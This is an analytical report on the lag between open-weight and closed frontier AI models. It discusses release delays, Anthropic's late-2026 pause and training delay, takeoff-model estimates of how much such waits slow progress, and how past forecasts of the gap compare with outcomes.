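A withdrawal could affect open-weight developers as well as customers. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to train their models on millions of exchanges with Claude. Developers can't collect exchanges from a model while it is withdrawn. The eighteen-day withdrawal was probably too short to make much difference, but a long one might slow the development of open-weight models and increase their lag behind the best internal models.

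The restrictions may have slightly slowed Anthropic's research too. The order barred its foreign employees from using the two models, and staff estimated at the time that Mythos 5 made them about five times as fast. The internal frontier was no lower, because Mythos 5 still existed, but fewer employees could use it to develop better models.

Axios suggests that American companies may now be wary of showing their best models in case the government intervenes again. Such caution would lengthen future release delays even if the government issued no further orders. Customers may also find ways around a withdrawal. The Japanese company Sakana AI launched Fugu Ultra, which switches between public models from several companies, and says it performs about as well as Mythos. If so, withdrawing one model needn't lower the public frontier by much, as long as the others remain available.

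### What Anthropic changed in November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November, six days after the Axios report on employees' safety fears.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. It has also postponed pretraining, the first long round of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep the models they already have.

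*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve future models.

Delaying a model's release is easy to confuse with delaying its training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to release in its headline but is mainly about the delay to training. It also reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

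| Measure | Effect on the internal frontier | Effect on the release delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause in general release | None directly | Longer, unless a rival releases an equally good model |
| Training delayed by at least six weeks | Slower | None directly |
| 14-day wait before research use | Slower, because later models arrive later | None directly |
| Staff moved to safety work | Probably slower | Possibly shorter, if it gets safeguards ready sooner |

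The effect of a release pause on open-weight models depends on how much their developers learn from public closed models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The release delay is two months, the public lag is six and the total lag is eight. Now suppose the company holds the model until July instead. If the open-weight developer doesn't need access to the public model, it still matches it in September, so the total lag stays at eight months and the public lag shrinks to two. If the developer needs six months of access to the public model, it matches it the following January, and the total lag grows to 12 months.

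After a pause in public releases, the lag between open-weight models and the best public models could shrink even though open-weight models had fallen further behind the best internal models.

A pause by every leading company would have a more extreme effect. Suppose they all stopped releasing models at the end of November 2026, and open-weight models kept improving at the same pace, six months behind. The published lag would stay at six months until the end of May 2027, when open-weight models matched the last public closed ones, and then drop to zero. Open-weight developers would appear to have caught up, but if the companies had been holding models for three months before the pause, the total lag would still be nine months.

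Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if only Anthropic paused, the public would probably get similar capabilities from a competitor fairly soon.

### How much the internal frontier slows down

The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the median postponement in the AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement, but even a week would be just a sixth of the training delay.

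The main reason is that Anthropic hasn't stopped its research. Staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models while they wait, then use what they learn in the postponed run. A few weeks earlier, annawang (2026) had warned in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that delays to training allow unused improvements in algorithms to build up.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. That could be true of the company's commercial position, because a competitor might release its next model first. But the internal frontier won't necessarily be six weeks behind where it would have been, especially as the competitor might now have the best internal model.

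Some readers doubted that the pause set Anthropic back by even six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on their later training anyway, but another thought that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Outsiders can't check whether the pause slowed Anthropic without knowing what it had planned for November.

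The 14-day wait might slow progress more, because it applies again and again. While a new model waits, researchers have to use the previous one, so each later model arrives a little later than it otherwise would. Lifland gives median estimates for two milestones, and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use the same organisation's takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence:

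| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants lawmakers to require. Lifland's range for white-collar work goes up to five months. The delays are still fairly short because the previous model is only slightly worse than the one researchers are waiting for.

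These estimates are very uncertain, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation because they come from closely related models. They also assume that companies keep to the wait throughout takeoff. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, for models that advance the frontier, so the experiment's effect could well be smaller.

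A waiting period could also make the release delay easier to measure. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, with an auditor, and could use the model only for safety testing until the wait ended. If the auditor published the filing dates after release, anyone could estimate how long the developer had held each model.

If the leaders slow down and open-weight developers don't, the lag behind the internal frontier shrinks. On these estimates, the November measures would shorten the lag by days or weeks. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the American companies' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6–12 months, which limits how long they could slow down alone without losing that lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and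 so would probably require an agreement with China.

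## Forecasts of the lag compared with what happened

How long the leaders can slow down without losing their lead depends partly on how the lag changes. People have been forecasting the lag since at least 2023, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Checking them is difficult mainly because forecasters seldom specify which lag they mean. A short lag behind the best public models doesn't refute a forecast of a long lag behind the best internal models, because closed companies may have held their models for months before releasing them.

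One of the best-known forecasts comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. The other forecasts in the table come from *AI 2027*.

| Forecast | Lag it concerns | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024: open and closed models diverge | Not specified | Wrong for the public lag in months, partly right in points, unknown for the total lag |
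| Alexander, 2025: open models stay a year or two behind | Not specified | Wrong for the public lag, probably too long for the total lag |
| AI 2027: an open-weight model matches Agent-0 in early 2026 | Public lag | Roughly right |
| AI 2027: DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 | Lag between two companies' internal models | Fits the public evidence, but nobody outside can confirm it |
| Kokotajlo, 2025: an open equivalent of the February 2027 model perhaps appears in 2028 | Total lag | Too early to judge |

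### Adding up the two parts of the total lag

Judging a forecast of the total lag requires an estimate of it. The public lags that people measured in 2026 run from about two months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, to ten months on private benchmarks. Documented release delays run from about half a month, the minimum for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, to at least six months for GPT-4. Adding these gives a very wide range, so the table also shows a narrower one without the extremes:

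| | Public lag | Release delay | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All estimates | 2–10 months | 0.5–6 months | 2.5–16 months |
| Without the extremes | 4–8 months | 2–4 months | 6–12 months |

In the second row, the public lag ranges from Epoch AI's average for early 2026 to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The release delay covers o3 and the general abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

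A total lag of 6–12 months is a reasonable guess, but it isn't a confidence interval. Total lag equals public lag plus release delay only when both are for the same level of capability, and these ranges combine figures for different models. Few levels have both figures:

| Level of capability | Public lag | Release delay | Total lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, matched by DeepSeek-V2 | About 14 months | At least 6 months | At least 20 months |
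| o3, matched by Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months | 3.8 months | 13.2 months |
| o3, if Qwen3-235B-Thinking had already matched it | 3.3 months | 3.8 months | 7.1 months |
| Mythos Preview at building attacks, if GLM-5.3 matched it first | None | About 6.5 months | About 6.5 months |

The last row shows that adding typical figures can overstate the lag. If no public closed model could build attacks as well as Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3 came out, GLM-5.3 itself ended the release delay, and the public lag was zero. Adding the usual hacking lag of 4–7 months to the 6.5 months would count some months twice.

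Most of the documented delays are also minimums, and they leave out models that companies never release, so the sum may be too low. The sum cannot show how long companies will hold back their current models.

### Aschenbrenner's divergence

In a passage that Dickson quotes, Aschenbrenner called the open models of 2024 "pretty good" but expected "far more divergence ahead", including "between the proprietary frontier and open source models". He reasoned that nearly all algorithmic progress was now happening inside the leading labs, which had stopped publishing it. He expected this divergence within "the next couple years", so the first half of 2026 is a fair time to check.

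Measured in months, the lag behind the best public models did not grow much. Epoch AI's average was 3.5 months for January 2023 to October 2025 and 4 months for early 2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing that the gap narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The main evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast is the study of 17 benchmarks, which found that the lag had grown since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. But open-weight models were closest to the frontier at that release, which came seven months after the forecast.

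Aschenbrenner has a better case if we measure the gap in points. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2-72B, released in June 2024, was 3 points below GPT-4o in Epoch AI's October 2025 scores. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because Epoch has refitted the scores since October. But the average gap from January 2023 to October 2025 was already 7 points, so much of the apparent growth comes from starting in a month when open models were unusually close.

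The gap also looks larger or smaller depending on what people use the models for. In mid-2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text ranking with a rating of 1507, and GLM-5.1, the best clearly open-weight model, was in about 27th place with 1471. Despite the difference in rank, the standard rating formula implies that voters would prefer Fable 5's answer to GLM-5.1's only about 55% of the time.

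Aschenbrenner was right that the labs would become more secretive. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a growing number of trade secrets, with outsiders no longer knowing even the size of closed models. But the leading labs didn't diverge as he expected. According to the talk, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had been "lapping each other" all year, and strong open-weight models had spread.

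Secrecy didn't have the effect he expected, perhaps partly because companies kept selling access to their models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones and ones derived from the United States. Sources of the second kind include smuggled chips, espionage, help from American models and distillation (training on another model's outputs). Both authors think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable.

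If they are right, Aschenbrenner's mechanism could still work once companies withhold models or block distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. That would be a late and fairly modest version of the divergence.

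The forecast can't be judged properly for the total lag without knowing how far ahead the internal frontier was in June 2024 and how far ahead it is now. The little available evidence points against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because GPT-4's total lag of at least 20 months, which ended shortly before he wrote, is longer than any documented since. But companies may have older unreleased models than outsiders know about.

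People who predicted that the lag would disappear did worse than Aschenbrenner. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2023 that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". On Manifold, a play-money forecasting site, 403 traders bet on whether open models would clearly be more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025. That market, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, resolved "no".

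The full title of *Prediction*, a post by the AI company Doubleword, forecasts a frontier open-source model on 3 December 2026. The post's own data are a good reason to doubt this, since the average gap across 18 datasets had stayed almost flat at just under five months. The gap in coding had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, but most other gaps had grown moderately. On 3 December, Raschka still put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier.

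### Alexander's year or two

Scott Alexander wrote in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the best open-source models in the scenario trail the leaders by "a year or two". He said the lag was already that long in April 2025 and forecast that it would stay the same: "we only say the trend will not change".

It isn't clear which lag Alexander meant. From 2027 onwards, the leading AIs in the scenario are internal models, which suggests he meant the total lag. But he presented the figure as an uncontroversial fact about 2025, and the estimates people were citing at the time compared public models. Dickson, for example, cited an Epoch AI estimate of about one year.

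If Alexander meant the public lag, he overestimated it, since none of the general estimates for 2026 reaches 12 months. His figure was probably already out of date when he wrote, because DeepSeek-R1 had matched several of o1-preview's results after 4.3 months. He was closer on the trend, since Epoch's average has barely changed.

If he meant the total lag, one year is possible but two years is unlikely. The o3 example gives 13.2 months at face value, and 12 months is the top of the narrower range above. A total lag of two years would require a release delay of 14 months even with a ten-month public lag, and no documented delay that has ended was close to that long.

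Alexander also predicted that fear of hacking would put pressure on open-weight developers to stop releasing models. That fear did emerge, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its hacking ability. But so far the fear seems to have had little effect on open-weight releases. Z.ai spent two weeks on safety work, then published GLM-5.3's weights. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, but that could easily have been for commercial reasons.

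### AI 2027's forecasts for 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that in early 2026 several public AIs would "match or exceed Agent-0, including an open-weights model". In their forecast, Agent-0 is the leading company's latest public model in late 2025, so the prediction concerns the lag behind the best public models. To check it, we have to decide which real model corresponds to Agent-0.

Release dates are a better guide than training compute to which real model Agent-0 corresponds to. Agent-0 took 10²⁷ operations to train, twice Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, and the forecasters think no company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5 by early 2026. OpenAI's main public model was GPT-5 until 13 November 2025 and then GPT-5.1 until 11 December. Kimi K2.6 passed both on ECI on 20 April 2026, slightly later than the forecast's "early 2026". Kimi K2.5 was only 1.8 points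 below GPT-5 in January, so it may already have caught up under Epoch's 5% rule. If Agent-0 corresponds to Gemini 3 Pro instead, even Kimi K2.6 fell just short. The forecast was therefore right to within a few months.

This comparison measures the open-weight model against the real frontier, which was less advanced than the fictional one in AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on its quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate raised to about 75% in July. AI 2027 had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% in CAISI's test in April 2026, well below what AI 2027 had expected of closed models nearly a year earlier.

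The lag was about as long as predicted, but all the developers had made less progress than predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading doesn't include this prediction because it covers only those for 2025.

The forecast for mid-2026 was that China's DeepCent would be "about six months behind the best OpenBrain models". The comparison includes both companies' unreleased models, so the forecast covers only the leader's head start in building models. The total open-weight lag also includes the time the follower holds a model before releasing it.

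In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was between 3.4 and 6 months behind the best public models, depending on the test. If Z.ai and the American companies held their models for equally long before release, the American companies' head start was also 3.4 to 6 months. If Z.ai held GLM-5.2 for only one month and the American companies held theirs for two to four, CAISI's estimate of six months becomes a head start of seven to nine. Six months is a sensible middle figure. The true head start could also be shorter if Chinese companies have very good private models, as Stamos suggests they may in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

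AI 2027 was nine months late in predicting when a company would first withhold a major model from the public. In its scenario, OpenBrain does this in January 2027, but Anthropic did it with Mythos Preview in April 2026. By June, however, the public had a model about as good for most work.

### The Manifold market and its wording

Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, a betting market based on Alexander's forecast, closes in 2030. In April 2026 traders put the chance of "yes" at 75%, but only 16 had taken part, so this is weak evidence of what informed people believe.

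In the comments, a user called moozooh objected that the question assumes a gap that doesn't exist. Moozooh estimated that Llama 2, released in July 2023, roughly matched GPT-3.5, which was about eight months older, and that DeepSeek-R1 was about four and a half months behind. The user put the best open models of late 2025 at most seven or eight months behind, and said the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. Moozooh also argued that without an agreed measure, the market would have to resolve according to Alexander's opinion, which made it "unfalsifiable".

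Another user, mitchellreynolds, took the year or two to mean roughly that open and closed models weren't swapping the lead every other month, and pointed out that the usual comparisons leave out the months when closed companies use their models internally, as Anthropic was doing with Mythos. moozooh answered that "at least one year" is a specific period, and that nobody knows how long Chinese companies hold back their models either. moozooh expected their delay to be shorter because they have fewer resources and put less work into safeguards.

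moozooh is right that the wording is specific and that the public lag is under a year. The claim about eight months goes too far, since Epoch AI counted about 14 months before an open-weight model caught up with GPT-4. And the point about Chinese companies doesn't fully answer the one about internal access, because the total lag already includes the time they hold their models.

The 75% figure looks much too high for the public lag. It is easier to defend for the total lag, especially if companies start withholding models for longer before 2030, but it still seems high. mitchellreynolds suggested asking whether the best open model will surpass the best closed one. That question would be easier to resolve, but it would not measure how long the lag is.

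Another market, Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, defines the lag precisely. It compares the release date of the best open model with that of the earliest closed model that was as capable, so it clearly concerns the public lag. Its traders expected a lag of 9.3 months for 2027 and gave a 26% chance of more than 12. A lag that stays above a year until 2030 must be above a year in 2027, so the two markets contradict each other if they concern the same lag. The second market has only two traders, so neither price deserves much weight.

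### The AI Futures Project's 2026 updates

The AI 2027 team has revised its forecasts several times in 2026, but mainly those of when AI will automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasting methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates hardly changed.

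The November update was a much bigger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in AI 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. The team now expects an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a lot.

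None of the three updates' headline forecasts covers the open-weight lag, release delays or the lead of internal models over public ones. In the most relevant passage of the November update, Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. That would shorten China's lag, but the open-weight lag would shrink only if the thieves, or someone they shared the model with, published what they had.
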